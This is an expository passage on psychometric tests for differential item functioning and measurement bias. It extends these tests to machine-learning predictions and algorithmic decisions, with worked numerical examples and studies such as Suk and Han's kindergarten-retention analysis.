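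The analyst first fits the equation with and without β2 and β3, then uses a likelihood ratio test to check whether the two terms together improve the fit. Separate tests of the coefficients then show the type of DIF. DIF is uniform if β2 differs from zero and β3 does not, as Suk and Han (2023) explain in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, which adapts these tests to algorithmic decisions. DIF is nonuniform if β3 differs from zero, whatever the value of β2.

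For the data in the Mantel-Haenszel table, β2 is about −0.49 and β3 is close to zero. The value of β2 agrees with the common odds ratio of 1.625, whose natural logarithm is 0.49.

For the crossing data, which produced a common odds ratio of exactly 1, β2 is 0 and β3 is −0.54 if the analyst codes the three score levels as −1, 0 and 1. With 300 people per group, chance would produce an interaction at least this large only about 2% of the time, so the analyst would find nonuniform DIF. If the codes were 0, 1 and 2 instead, β3 would stay the same but β2 would become 0.54, because zero would now be the lowest score level. β2 is therefore hard to interpret alone when β3 differs from zero.

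Both methods match people on an observed score that contains error. If two groups differ in average θ, their members with the same score can also differ in average θ, as in the earlier example of men and women who scored 20 on a depression scale. A fair item can then appear to have DIF, especially on a short or unreliable test.

### Tests from item response theory

Item response theory treats θ as a latent variable, so analysts can compare the groups' curves at the same θ instead of at the same observed score.

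| Test | What the analyst compares | Type of DIF it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | The fit of one shared curve with the fit of separate curves | Uniform and nonuniform | Bias that the anchor items share |
| Lord's chi-square | The item's estimated parameters in the two groups | Uniform and nonuniform | Bias that the anchor items share |
| Signed area | The area between the curves, counted as negative where the focal group does better | Mainly uniform | Crossing curves whose areas cancel |
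| Unsigned area | The whole area between the curves | Uniform and nonuniform | The direction of the DIF |
| Mean residual | The average gap between actual and predicted answers in each group | Uniform | Crossing curves whose gaps cancel |
| Mean squared residual | The average squared gap in each group | Nonuniform | A shift that leaves answers equally predictable |

Analysts also use the likelihood ratio test to compare factor models. If each curve has a difficulty and a discrimination parameter, giving each group its own curve for an item adds two parameters, so the test has two degrees of freedom. The anchor items keep the same curves for both groups.

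Area measures also show how large the DIF is. The area between the shifted curves in the first table is 0.5, which is the difference in difficulty. For the crossing curves, the signed area is 0, but the unsigned area is about 1.39.

But the unsigned area can reflect a consistent disadvantage to one group less clearly than the signed area does, as Feinstein (1995) found in *Effects of Differing Item Parameters on Closed-Interval DIF Statistics*. Feinstein simulated a 75-item test in which each item's difficulty varied at random between the groups. When the items were equally difficult on average, the signed area averaged only 0.08, but the unsigned area averaged 0.89 because random gaps in either direction added to it. When the items were 0.9 units harder for the focal group on average, the signed area rose to 0.69 and the unsigned area only to 1.01.

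Both areas can also become infinite if the groups differ in the guessing parameter, because the curves then never meet at the lower end. Analysts avoid this by measuring the area over a limited range of θ, such as the range from −3.5 to 3.5 that Feinstein used.

Residual-based tests, which Lim and colleagues introduced in 2022, need only one fitted model. The analyst uses that model to predict everyone's answers, then subtracts the predictions from the actual answers to get the residuals. Suppose the model predicts the average of the two groups' results at each score level. In the Mantel-Haenszel table, the reference group does 5 percentage points better than predicted at every level and the focal group 5 points worse, so the difference in mean residuals indicates DIF. In the crossing data, the mean residual is zero in both groups, but the mean squared residual is 0.192 in the reference group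 and 0.225 in the focal group, because ability predicts the focal group's answers less well. Suk and Han also describe a third statistic that combines the mean residual and the mean squared residual and can detect either type of DIF.

### Anchors and purification

Each of these procedures depends on other items being fair. A total score includes the suspected items, and an anchor item may itself have DIF. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* that badly chosen anchors lead to more false alarms and make real DIF harder to detect.

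A matching score can also fail because it measures the wrong mixture of skills. Zieky's example is a mathematics test with many algebra questions and few geometry questions. People with the same total score are similar in algebra but may differ in geometry, so the geometry questions can show DIF even if nothing is wrong with them.

Analysts often try to clean the matching score by a procedure called purification:

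1. They test every item for DIF, matching people on all the items.
2. They remove the flagged items from the matching score.
3. They test every item again, matching people on the items that remain.

ETS uses this two-stage approach, while other analysts repeat the steps until the list of flagged items stops changing.

Whether purification succeeds depends on how many items have DIF. For example, a test might have ten items that measure ability equally well, three of which favour the reference group by 1.0 in log-odds. Matching on the total score roughly compares each item with the average item, which favours the reference group by 0.3. The three biased items then appear to favour the reference group by 0.7, and the seven fair items appear to favour the focal group by 0.3. These values are about 1.6 and 0.7 on the ETS scale, so with a large enough sample the biased items would fall into class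 C and the fair ones into class A. Removing the biased items from the matching score would correct the estimates.

Now suppose that six of the ten items have the same bias. The average item favours the reference group by 0.6, so the biased items appear to favour it by only 0.4, while the four fair items appear to favour the focal group by 0.6. The biased items would fall into class A and the fair ones into class B. If an analyst removed the class B items, the matching score would consist entirely of biased items, and all six would appear to have no bias.

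Chen and colleagues warn that when several items have DIF, biased items can hide one another (masking) and make fair items look biased (swamping). *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures* (Zwick, Ye and Isham, 2013) examined purification in simulations and challenged the common assumption that it always makes DIF results more accurate.

### Bias that every item shares

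If all ten items favoured the reference group by 1.0, every item would match the average and none would show DIF, so the whole bias would look like impact. This could plausibly happen if groups react differently to a test's instructions, an example Feinstein mentions, or if men understate every symptom on a depression questionnaire.

Item response theory does not remove this problem. Feinstein wrote that it eases the circularity of matching people on a total score, but Chen and colleagues show that it leaves the same ambiguity as in factor models. In their model, the log-odds of a correct answer to item j are

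a_jθ + d_j + γ_jx

where d_j is the easiness of the item, x is 1 for the focal group and 0 for the reference group, and γ_j is the item's DIF. Raising the focal group's average θ by any number c and subtracting a_j × c from each γ_j leaves the predicted answers unchanged. A known anchor item would settle the matter by fixing one of the γ values at zero.

*A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) connects this problem with an objection that Gregory Camilli raised in 1993. Camilli called DIF "ipsative", meaning roughly that analysts can measure it only relative to the other items in the same test. Which items show DIF therefore depends on which ones the analyst trusts to be free of it.

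Bechger and colleagues illustrate this with an invented test of three arithmetic items, taken by pupils in the last year of primary school and the first year of secondary school. Item 1 is 365 − 277, item 2 is (4 + 2 × 3) − 7, and item 3 involves adding fractions. Item 1 is half a unit easier than item 2 for primary pupils but one unit harder for secondary pupils. Items 2 and 3 differ in difficulty by the same amount in both groups.

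An analyst could trust items 2 and 3, because they are the largest set that agrees, and conclude that item 1 has DIF. But subject experts might trust item 1, because simple subtraction should be easy for both groups, and conclude that items 2 and 3 have DIF because some primary pupils don't know the rules for the order of operations. The two models fit the data equally well, but with a pass mark fixed on the primary pupils' scale, half of the secondary pupils would pass under one model and about 10% under the other.

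Zieky answers the worry about circularity by saying that test developers gather separate evidence that the scores support appropriate conclusions. The more evidence they have, the more confidently they can use the scores for matching. This is reasonable, since the evidence has to come from outside the test, but not all evidence of validity bears on shared bias. Showing that a test gives consistent results doesn't help, because a test can consistently underestimate everyone in one group. Later grades or job performance are more useful, but as shown earlier, a test can have predictive bias without measurement bias, and vice versa.

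Many analysts instead assume that most items are fair. Chen and colleagues give a practical reason for this in educational testing, where experts can review and replace only a small number of items. But the assumption may not hold for a particular test. Bechger and colleagues analysed 15 items from an intelligence test that 424 twelve-year-olds had taken on a computer and 572 on paper. The items looked identical in both versions, yet their relative difficulties differed. The items appeared to form three clusters of seven, three and five items, within which relative difficulties stayed the same. Even the largest cluster contained fewer than half of the items, so an analyst could not rely on most items being fair.

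Bechger and colleagues propose testing pairs of items. The difference in difficulty between two items is defined within each group, so analysts can check whether it differs between groups without choosing an anchor. This can show that a test contains DIF, but not which item in a pair is responsible. Bechger and colleagues suggest that clusters of items may measure different abilities that are related differently in the two groups. Their method can't detect a bias that all items share equally, because such a bias leaves the differences between items unchanged.

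### Methods without fixed groups or anchors

Newer methods relax some of these requirements. Rasch trees, which Carolin Strobl and colleagues introduced in 2015, do not require the analyst to define the groups in advance. They use the Rasch model, in which all items have the same discrimination. The analyst supplies background variables such as age, sex and first language, and an algorithm then works as follows:

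1. It fits one Rasch model to everyone.
2. It tests whether the items' difficulties change with any of the background variables.
3. If they do, it splits the sample at the point where the change is clearest.
4. It repeats the process in each part until it finds no further significant change.

The algorithm might find that a set of items works differently for women over 45, a group the analyst might not have thought to compare. But it can use only the variables the analyst supplies. Chen and colleagues regard tree-based methods as a form of purification, and note that these methods do not provide valid p-values for individual items.

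Regularised models address the choice of anchors. The analyst allows every item to have DIF but adds a penalty that grows with the total size of the DIF effects. In the notation above, an algorithm minimises

−log-likelihood + λ × Σ|γ_j|

The number λ controls how strong the penalty is. The penalty shrinks small DIF effects to exactly zero, and the items with zero effects serve as anchors. This resolves the ambiguity between impact and DIF by favoring explanations with little DIF. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such models can detect DIF accurately, but point out that the models require a lot of computation and do not guarantee a chosen rate of false alarms.

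Their own method uses a similar idea but also provides valid p-values and confidence intervals. Among the versions of the model that fit equally well, it selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute DIF effects. Suppose ten items have a discrimination of 1, and two of them favour the focal group by 1. In the correct version, the absolute effects add up to 2. If the two biased items were treated as fair, the other eight would each need an effect of −1, for an absolute total of 8, so the method selects the correct version.

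If eight items favoured the focal group and only two were fair, the method would treat the eight biased items as fair and the two fair items as biased against the focal group, adding 1 to the estimated difference in θ. When all items have the same discrimination, the method works if more than half of them are free of DIF. It can also work with fewer fair items if some of the biased items favour each group. For example, it would still give the right answer with four items favouring each group and two fair ones.

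*A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) describes a model that detects DIF without known groups or known anchors. The model sorts people into latent classes, which are unobserved groups that it infers from patterns in their answers. It also estimates uniform and nonuniform DIF between the classes, again with a penalty that favours explanations with little DIF.

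Wallin and Huang applied the model to 4,967 people's answers to 14 personality items about being analytical and tough-minded. Two classes described the data better than one or three, and the smaller class contained about 11% of respondents. Gender was the background variable most clearly associated with class membership, but they caution that the DIF they found is between the classes, not between men and women. An analyst who wants to know whether a test disadvantages women still has to compare women with men.

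Ten of the 14 items showed some DIF. Eight had lower discrimination in the smaller class, and none had higher. This fits poorly with the assumption that DIF is uncommon, because lower discrimination across many items is hard to distinguish from a smaller spread of θ. Wallin and Huang advise caution when DIF is widespread.

In simulations with two classes, the model detected at least 96% of the items with DIF and wrongly flagged between about 1% and 18% of the items without it. It classified people less accurately. With two equally large classes, 15 items and 1,000 respondents, it put 31% of people in the wrong class, although even using the true parameters would have misplaced 29%.

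The simulated DIF was also very large. Uniform effects ranged from 1 to 1.5 in log-odds, while 0.64 is large enough for class C at ETS. The largest uniform effect in the personality data was 0.16, so the simulations provide little evidence that the model can reliably detect effects of that size.

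## What counts as measurement bias in a trained model?

The tests described so far all start from people's answers to items. A trained model usually has no items, but like a questionnaire, it turns evidence about a person into a number for their level of a construct. D'Mello, Tay and Southwell (2022), in *Psychological Measurement in the Information Age*, describe psychological measurement as data plus inference. One of their examples is a model that uses eye-tracking features, such as how often and for how long a reader's gaze rests on one spot, to estimate whether the reader's mind is wandering, with readers' own reports as labels.

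Some models measure many constructs at once. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes Chiron, a model that scores people on 109 constructs.

### Where the likeness to a questionnaire fails

A model combines features much as a questionnaire totals answers, but the features usually weren't designed to measure the construct. Questionnaire designers choose each item because it should reflect the construct, and reviewers can read it and object. Models often use emails, social media posts or GPS coordinates, which people produced for other reasons. Reviewers can guess why "I had crying spells" might work differently for men and women, but they can't easily do the same for a set of coordinates, as Tay, Woo and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias (MLMB)*. Some neural networks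 also learn their own features from raw text or video, which leaves no fixed list to review.

A factor model's loadings also differ from a trained model's weights, because loadings describe how strongly answers depend on θ, whereas the weights are set to best predict the label. If women in the training data have higher labels than men, a word that women use more often can receive a positive weight even if it has nothing to do with the construct. D'Mello and colleagues note that models with very different structures can make similar predictions, so a model's weights are weak evidence of how a behaviour relates to the construct.

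The most serious difference is that a trained model relates features to a label, which is itself an observed score with error, while factor models and item response theory relate answers to a latent variable. In the chapter *Validity, Fairness, and Technology-based Assessment* (2023), Lane notes that developers of automated scoring use human scores both to train a model and to evaluate it. Errors in those scores can therefore distort both the model and its evaluation.

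### Two signs of bias

Tay and colleagues define machine-learning measurement bias as a trained model functioning differently between groups. One of the two signs they describe is that people with the same label get different predictions depending on their group. In a plot of predictions against labels with a separate line for each group, the lines may be parallel, as with uniform DIF, or cross, as with nonuniform DIF.

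As with crossing item curves, the differences can then cancel in the groups' averages.

The other sign is unequal accuracy, for example if predictions correlate 0.6 with the labels in one group and only 0.4 in another.

The Chiron paper uses "measurement bias" differently, for distortions such as scores that cover a narrower range than people's self-reports, or that change when the same evidence is reordered. These distortions may affect every group alike. In *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) call errors that raise or lower everyone's scores "inaccuracy" and use "bias" only for errors that affect groups differently.

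There is also a difference between measurement invariance, which compares people with the same θ, and the signs that Tay and colleagues describe, which compare people with the same label. If ŷ is the prediction and y is the label, the second comparison tests whether

P(ŷ | y, G) = P(ŷ | y)

A model can pass this test without being invariant. If it exactly reproduces the scores of a questionnaire that overstates women's depression, neither sign of bias appears, yet women get higher predictions than equally depressed men. Tay and colleagues count biased labels as a source of measurement bias in machine learning, and advise researchers to test the label for invariance before looking for bias at later stages.

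### How bias enters a model

To explain where bias comes from, Tay and colleagues extend the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik published in 1956. People cannot see a stranger's extraversion, so they infer it from cues such as a loud voice or a ready smile. In the simplest application to machine learning, the trained model takes the observer's place. The extended version has more steps:

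1. A person has some level of the construct, such as extraversion.
2. The platform, such as a social media site or a video interview, brings out a particular version of it. Someone may be more extraverted online than in person.
3. The person expresses this version in words, gestures and other behaviour.
4. Software converts the behaviour into features.
5. The model combines the features into a prediction, using weights that an algorithm chose to match a separate and fallible measure of the construct, the label.

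Bias can enter through the label or at any step after the first. Most of the examples in this table are hypothetical, but reviews of job interview research support the one about smiling.

| Source of bias | What can differ between groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The label that people get at a given level of the construct | A conscientiousness questionnaire asks about behaviours more common among men, so men score higher than equally conscientious women |
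| Construct on the platform | How the construct appears there | Younger people have less settled careers, so their personality on LinkedIn may relate differently to their general personality |
| Behavioural expression | How people at the same level behave | Women smile and nod more than men in interviews |
| Computing of features | The features that software extracts from the same behaviour | Applicants with slow internet connections have video that lags, which makes their features less reliable |
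| Training | The features or weights that the model uses | A model scores men on tone of voice and women on facial expressions |

Errors can also build up across steps. Speech recognition software tends to be less accurate for some dialects. If a second model rates how positive the transcribed words are, and a personality model uses those ratings as features, transcription errors can affect the personality scores. Tay and colleagues therefore recommend checking the stages in order, because a difference at one stage is hard to interpret until the analyst has dealt with the earlier stages. Some of these checks require people to code behaviour by hand, which is practical for only a few behaviours.

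The choice of training data also matters. Booth and colleagues give the example of a model that judges job applicants' suitability and has learned only from white people. It may miss behaviours that signal competence in other groups, and it may give weight to behaviours that signal competence only among white people. Booth and colleagues call the first problem deficiency and the second contamination.

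The last row of the table is the most debatable. Tay and colleagues regard a model that uses different features or weights for different groups as biased, even if its predictions do not differ between groups at equal labels, because it applies "different yardsticks". But different weights can also remove bias. Suppose women use two more emotional words per minute than equally extraverted men, and a model adds half a point for each emotional word per minute. The model gives women one point too many, and a separate intercept for women would correct this. The original model is biased under the formal definition of invariance, and the corrected model is not.

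Tay and colleagues see merit in this argument, but want researchers to justify any difference between groups in how a model works. Their concern is strongest when the evidence differs between groups, as in the table, because tone of voice and facial expressions may reflect different constructs. That seems better described as a doubt about what the model measures than as bias in itself. Group-specific scoring may also be illegal in hiring. Tay and colleagues note that the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits adjusting scores by race or sex, and think this probably covers standardising features separately for each group.

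### Is unequal accuracy a form of measurement bias?

Comparing accuracy between groups is an established check on automated scoring. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) suggests comparing how closely human and machine scores agree in each group, as well as comparing their averages.

There is a good argument for treating unequal accuracy as measurement bias. Invariance requires the whole distribution of predictions at each θ to be the same across groups, so a model violates it if its predictions at a given θ scatter more widely for one group. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, argued that fairness requires strict invariance, which includes equal residual variances.

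But accuracy also depends on how much people in a group differ from one another. Suppose a model works identically in every group, with predictions equal to θ plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.75. The correlation between the predictions and θ is 0.80 in a group where θ has a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.55 in a group where it has a standard deviation of 0.5.

Noisy labels can have a similar effect. A label's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from θ. If predictions correlate 0.7 with θ in both groups, but the label's reliability is 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, the predictions will correlate with the labels at about 0.66 in the first group and 0.54 in the second.

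Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, demonstrated the problem with simulated models. They used human scores, from 1 to 4, for the answers of 4,452 people on a spoken English test, with equal numbers from six native-language groups. One simulated model's only feature was the human score plus random noise, so it could not treat the language groups differently.

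This model's scores correlated 0.83 with the human scores. Yet on average, German speakers' scores were 0.13 standard deviations too low and Japanese speakers' were 0.11 too high, both above the usual threshold for concern of 0.10. Accuracy also differed slightly by language. These differences arose because the noise led the model to predict scores closer to the middle of the scale, so it scored strong speakers too low and weak speakers too high. German speakers were stronger on average, with a mean human score of 3.35 compared with 2.29 for Japanese speakers. When Loukina and colleagues selected responses so that every language group had the same distribution of human scores, the differences in average error almost vanished and accuracy no longer differed significantly.

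Another simulated model predicted scores only from test-takers' native country and the country where they took the test. In the full sample, native language explained 0.2% of the variance in this model's errors, compared with 5.8% for the noisy model, so the model that ignored test-takers' English looked fairer by this measure. Comparing test-takers with the same human score reversed the result. Native language then explained a further 20.7% of the variance in the geographical model's errors and had no significant effect on the noisy model's.

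Unequal accuracy is therefore better treated as a reason to look for bias than as bias in itself. It counts as measurement bias if one group's predictions still scatter more widely, or follow the construct less closely, after the analyst accounts for differences in θ and for error in the labels. Reporting scatter separately from systematic error also helps. *FairTree* (2026), which proposes a method similar to Rasch trees for auditing trained models, separates the two with a bias-variance decomposition.

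### Why an unbiased model can look biased

Comparing people with the same human score worked for Loukina and colleagues because they built their noisy model from those scores, which therefore served as θ. But real labels contain error. In their data, two raters' scores for the same response correlated only 0.66.

To see what this error does, suppose a model has one feature, x, and its prediction is ŷ = a + bx. The feature and the label both reflect the construct:

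x = θ + e

y = θ + u

The errors e and u are normally distributed with mean zero, are independent of θ and of each other, and have the same distributions in both groups. Within each group, θ is also normally distributed. Its variance is the same in both groups, but its mean is μ₁ in group 1 and μ₂ in group 2. The label has the same reliability, ρ, in both groups.

Among people with the same θ, the average prediction is a + bθ in both groups. Predictions also vary around that average in the same way, because e has the same distribution in both groups. The model therefore has no measurement bias.

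Now suppose an analyst matches people on the label instead. A person's label may be high because θ is high or because u is high. The expected value of θ therefore lies between the person's label and their group's average:

E(θ | y, g) = ρy + (1 − ρ)μ_g

The average prediction at that label is

E(ŷ | y, g) = a + b[ρy + (1 − ρ)μ_g]

Subtracting group 2's average from group 1's leaves

b(1 − ρ)(μ₁ − μ₂)

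For example, let a = 0, b = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, and let the groups' means be 0.5 and 0. Among people with a label of 1, the expected value of θ is 0.9 in group 1 and 0.8 in group 2, so their average predictions are 0.45 and 0.40. The unbiased model appears to favour group 1 by 0.05.

If θ and e each have a standard deviation of 1, this gap is only about 7% of the standard deviation of the predictions within a group. But with 5,000 people in each group, the gap would be more than four standard errors from zero, so a significance test would almost certainly flag it. The gap would be much larger, at 0.32, if b were 0.8, ρ were 0.6 and the groups' means were 1 apart.

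The same error can hide real bias. If the model in the first example gave everyone in group 2 an extra 0.05, it would be biased in their favour, but people with the same label would get the same average prediction in both groups.

Matching samples on their labels does not solve the problem. Tay and colleagues suggest choosing people so that the labels have the same distribution in each group, then comparing the groups' average predictions. In the example, the gap of 0.05 exists at every value of the label, so it would remain in those averages. In 1942, Robert Thorndike warned of such regression fallacies in matched groups. Tay and colleagues cite his warning but treat it as a concern about whether results from matched samples generalise.

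They also suggest checking whether the difference between the groups' average predictions is larger or smaller than the difference between their average labels, which doesn't require matching. The unbiased model fails this check too, because the groups' average labels differ by 0.5 but their average predictions differ by only 0.25.

These failures follow from a more general result in *On the Misuse of Manifest Variables in the Detection of Measurement Bias* (Meredith and Millsap, 1992). Matching on an observed score often gives a different answer from matching on θ unless the score is Bayes sufficient, which roughly means that once we know the score, the other observed data contain no further information about θ. The total score on a test has this property under the Rasch model, and the score on a long test can have it under certain conditions. A label for a trained model generally lacks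 it. For example, even if we know someone's questionnaire score, their speech may give us more information about how depressed they are.

### Correcting for error in the label

A more reliable label can reduce the false gap. Cole and Preacher (2014) reviewed the effects of measurement error on path analysis, a method for modelling relationships among several variables. They recommend using more reliable measures, correcting for unreliability, or combining several measures in a latent variable model. All of these can help here. For example, averaging four ratings that each have a reliability of 0.8 and independent errors raises the reliability to about 0.94, which reduces the false gap from 0.05 to about 0.015.

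If the reliability is known, the analyst can also match people on expected θ instead of the label. In the example, a person in group 1 with a label of 1 has an expected θ of 0.9, and so does a person in group 2 with a label of 1.125. The average prediction for such people is 0.45 in both groups, so the false gap disappears. However, this correction uses each group's average label as its average θ, so if the label is biased, the bias carries over into the matching.

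Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, used a MIMIC model to combine several measures of patients' health. Earlier research on the data had shown that an algorithm trained to predict health-care costs underestimated how ill black patients were. Adjusting the cost predictions for race only slightly reduced the racial gap in chronic conditions among patients with similar risk scores. Predicting a latent health variable, based on costs, chronic conditions and other measures, reduced the gap substantially. Some improvement was to be expected, since chronic conditions were among the measures that defined latent health.

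An analyst could test an existing model in a similar way, by adding its prediction to a latent variable model as another indicator of θ and testing it for DIF. The latent variable model can estimate each group's average θ, so the analyst doesn't need matched samples. Tay and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no comparable procedure existed for machine-learning measurement bias. In the same year, Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey published *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*.

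These corrections for unreliability usually require the errors in the labels and the features to be independent. They may not be if human raters judge the same video that the model analyses, because an applicant's nervousness that day could affect both. Suppose that in the example, shared errors make x rise by an average of 0.9 within each group for each extra point on the label, instead of 0.8. The false gap is then only 0.025. An analyst who assumed independent errors would subtract 0.05, making the unbiased model appear to favour group 2.

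## How can the tests be run on a model's predictions?

An analyst can test a trained model much as psychometricians test an item for DIF. The model's prediction replaces the answer to the item, and another measure of the construct replaces the total score. The analyst needs each person's prediction, group and value on the matching variable, but not the model's features or weights. A workable procedure is:

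1. Score people whose data the developers did not use to train the model. A model can partly memorise its training labels, which pulls everyone's predictions towards their labels and hides differences between groups.
2. Choose the reference and focal groups before looking at the results. Count the people in each, especially at the ends of the scale.
3. Choose a matching variable and explain why it is a fair measure of the construct in both groups. This is often the label, once the analyst has tested the label itself for DIF.
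4. Test whether predictions differ by group among people with the same value of the matching variable.
5. Plot the predictions against the matching variable, with a separate curve for each group.
6. Estimate the size of any difference at several levels of the matching variable, with confidence intervals.

### What the regression coefficients mean

Predictions are often continuous scores, so linear regression can replace the logistic regression used for items:

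ŷ = β0 + β1y + β2G + β3yG

Here ŷ is the prediction, y is the label, and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. As with items, a nonzero β2 alone corresponds to uniform DIF and a nonzero β3 to nonuniform DIF. If the analyst first subtracts the average label from y, β2 is the gap between the groups at the average label.

Suppose a model predicts CES-D totals from speech recordings, and the average label is 20. Men with a label of 20 get an average prediction of 16, and men's predictions rise by 0.6 for each extra point on the label. The table gives three invented patterns for women. A positive gap means women get higher predictions than men with the same label.

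| Women's line | β2 | β3 | Gap at a label of 10 | Gap at 20 | Gap at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel to men's | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Crosses men's | 0 | 0.15 | −1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Diverges from men's | 3 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |

The analyst tests for a difference by fitting the equation with and without the terms that contain G and comparing the fit. *difContinuous* (Hladka and Beland, 2025), an R function, makes this comparison for items with continuous scores. It can test for uniform DIF, nonuniform DIF or both. It also accepts a matching variable from outside the test, so an analyst could supply the predictions as the item and the labels as the matching variable. The function returns the change in R², which is the extra share of the variance in scores that the group terms explain.

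The change in R² can understate a difference that affects few people. If labels have a standard deviation of 10 in each sex and predictions scatter around the lines with a standard deviation of 6, the change in R² is about 0.03 for the parallel lines and 0.007 for the crossing lines, even though women with a label of 40 get three extra points in both cases.

Crossing lines are also harder to detect. With 100 men and 100 women, the test of β2 would almost always find the parallel gap, but the test of β3 would find the crossing lines less than half the time.

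Error in the label can create a false gap between the groups, so a nonzero β2 does not prove bias. If the label's reliability is 0.8 in both groups and women's average label is five points higher, this error alone would produce a gap of 0.6 × (0.2 / 0.8) × 5 = 0.75 points. An analyst who knows the reliability can compare the observed gap with this figure instead of zero.

### Four ways to compare groups

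Regression is one of four strategies that Tay and colleagues describe for finding machine-learning measurement bias.

| Strategy | What the analyst compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching at score levels | Predictions for people in different groups with the same label | Needs enough people from each group at every level |
| Comparing distributions | The average and spread of predictions, in groups whose labels have the same distribution | Opposite biases can cancel, and matched samples may be unrepresentative |
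| Comparing accuracy | How closely predictions follow labels in each group | Depends on how much the people in each group differ from one another |
| Regression | The lines that relate predictions to labels in each group | Sensitive to group sizes, restricted ranges and the shape of the relationship |

Matching at score levels is the easiest to explain, but the analyst has to check several levels, because in the crossing pattern men and women with a label of 20 get the same average prediction. Analysts with small samples often have to combine neighbouring labels into bands, and the groups' average labels can differ within a band. If women in the band from 10 to 20 have an average label of 16 and men have an average of 14, women's predictions will average 1.2 points higher even if the model treats everyone alike.

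Comparing distributions shows whether bias affects the groups' overall results. But in the crossing pattern, men and women have the same average prediction if their labels have the same distribution. Comparing the spread would reveal the bias in this case, because the standard deviation of predictions is about 9.6 for women and 8.5 for men. Tay and colleagues warn that finding no difference between distributions does not rule out bias.

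Comparing correlations would not reveal the parallel pattern, in which women get three extra points at every level, because predictions correlate 0.71 with the labels in both sexes.

Regression is the best default because it uses everyone's data, does not require matched samples and distinguishes the two types of DIF. Its main risk is that the fitted line has the wrong shape. If predictions level off at high labels for everyone, and women tend to have higher labels than men, straight lines fitted to the two groups will have different slopes even though people with the same label get the same predictions. Plotting predictions against labels would reveal the curve. Regression also compares only average predictions at each label, so the analyst should separately check whether predictions scatter more widely around the line in one group.

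### Testing decisions instead of scores

Organisations often turn a model's score into a decision, such as whether to interview an applicant. Suk and Han adapted DIF tests to such decisions and named the property they test for differential algorithmic functioning (DAF). Their definition uses the decision D, which is 1 or 0, the group G, and a fair attribute W. The fair attribute is one or more variables that people accept as a legitimate basis for the decision. An algorithm has DAF if

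P(D = 1 | W, G = focal) ≠ P(D = 1 | W, G = reference)

This is the definition of DIF with the decision in place of the answer and W in place of θ. DAF is uniform if the odds ratio between the groups is the same at every level of W but is not 1, and nonuniform if the ratio changes with W.

Suk and Han adapted three tests:

- For the Mantel-Haenszel test, the analyst divides W into bands and compares the groups' decisions within each band. The test needs no assumption about how decisions depend on W, but it can miss nonuniform DAF.
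- For logistic regression, the analyst predicts the decision from W, G and their product. This test can identify both types of DAF, but it may raise false alarms if the equation has the wrong shape.
- For the residual-based test, the analyst predicts the decision from W alone, without using the group. Item response models do not suit decisions, so Suk and Han use an ensemble that combines several machine-learning methods. The analyst then compares the groups' average residuals and average squared residuals.

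They tried the tests on simulated decisions about 1,000 people in each group. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 simulated data sets in which each test found a difference. They set the DAF effect at 0.4 in log-odds, which for uniform DAF is an odds ratio of 1.49.

| Test | No DAF | Uniform DAF | Nonuniform DAF that cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantel-Haenszel | 4.1% | 97.2% | 4.8% |
| Logistic regression, both types | 5.6% | 95.3% | 80.7% |
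| Residual-based, both types | 5.2% | 95.1% | 76.9% |
| Equal decision rates, ignoring W | 4.0% | 94.5% | 4.1% |

In the last column, the algorithm favours one group at low levels of W and the other at high levels. The Mantel-Haenszel test and the comparison of overall rates detected this no more often than chance.

### Which pupils should repeat a year?

Suk and Han then built an algorithm to recommend whether children should repeat kindergarten, a practice known in the United States as grade retention. They used data on 11,532 pupils from a national study that began in 1998. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted whether each child would actually repeat the year. It used 60 variables, including test scores, teachers' ratings, family background, gender, race, ethnicity and poverty.

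For the fair attribute, they used factor analysis to combine six scores from reading, mathematics and general knowledge tests taken in the autumn and spring of kindergarten. They reasoned that retention should depend on general ability and not on one subject. The algorithm recommended retention when a child's predicted probability reached a threshold, and they tried thresholds from 0.25 to 0.50 in steps of 0.05.

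Retention rates differed by gender, race, ethnicity and poverty at every threshold. Most tests also found DAF at thresholds up to 0.40, so pupils with similar test scores had different chances of retention. The DAF was nonuniform for gender, race and ethnicity. For poverty, the residual-based test found nonuniform DAF at thresholds below 0.40, but logistic regression found none at any threshold.

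Suk and Han concluded that a threshold above 0.40 could make the algorithm free of DAF. But the tests may have had too little data to detect DAF. In a later analysis of white and black pupils from the same study, Suk and Han put the average estimated probability of repeating kindergarten at 0.039, so an algorithm that requires a probability above 0.40 will probably select very few children.

The chance of detecting a disparity depends on how many pupils the algorithm retains. Suppose there are several thousand pupils of each sex, and boys' odds of being retained are 1.5 times those of girls with the same test scores. A test will detect this disparity more than 90% of the time if the algorithm retains 180 boys and 120 girls, but only about 29% of the time if it retains 30 boys and 20 girls.

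Some evidence suggests that low power is not the whole explanation. Comparing overall retention rates still revealed differences at a threshold of 0.50, so the sample was large enough to detect some gaps. However, those gaps include differences in achievement, so they are probably larger than the gaps between pupils with equal test scores. In Suk and Han's plot for a threshold of 0.45, the curves also separate somewhat by race and poverty among pupils with the lowest scores, who are presumably most at risk of retention.

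The results above 0.40 are therefore weak evidence of fairness. Confidence intervals for the odds ratios would show whether the data rule out a serious disparity. An analyst could also regress the predicted probabilities on W and group before applying any threshold, which would use all 11,532 pupils.

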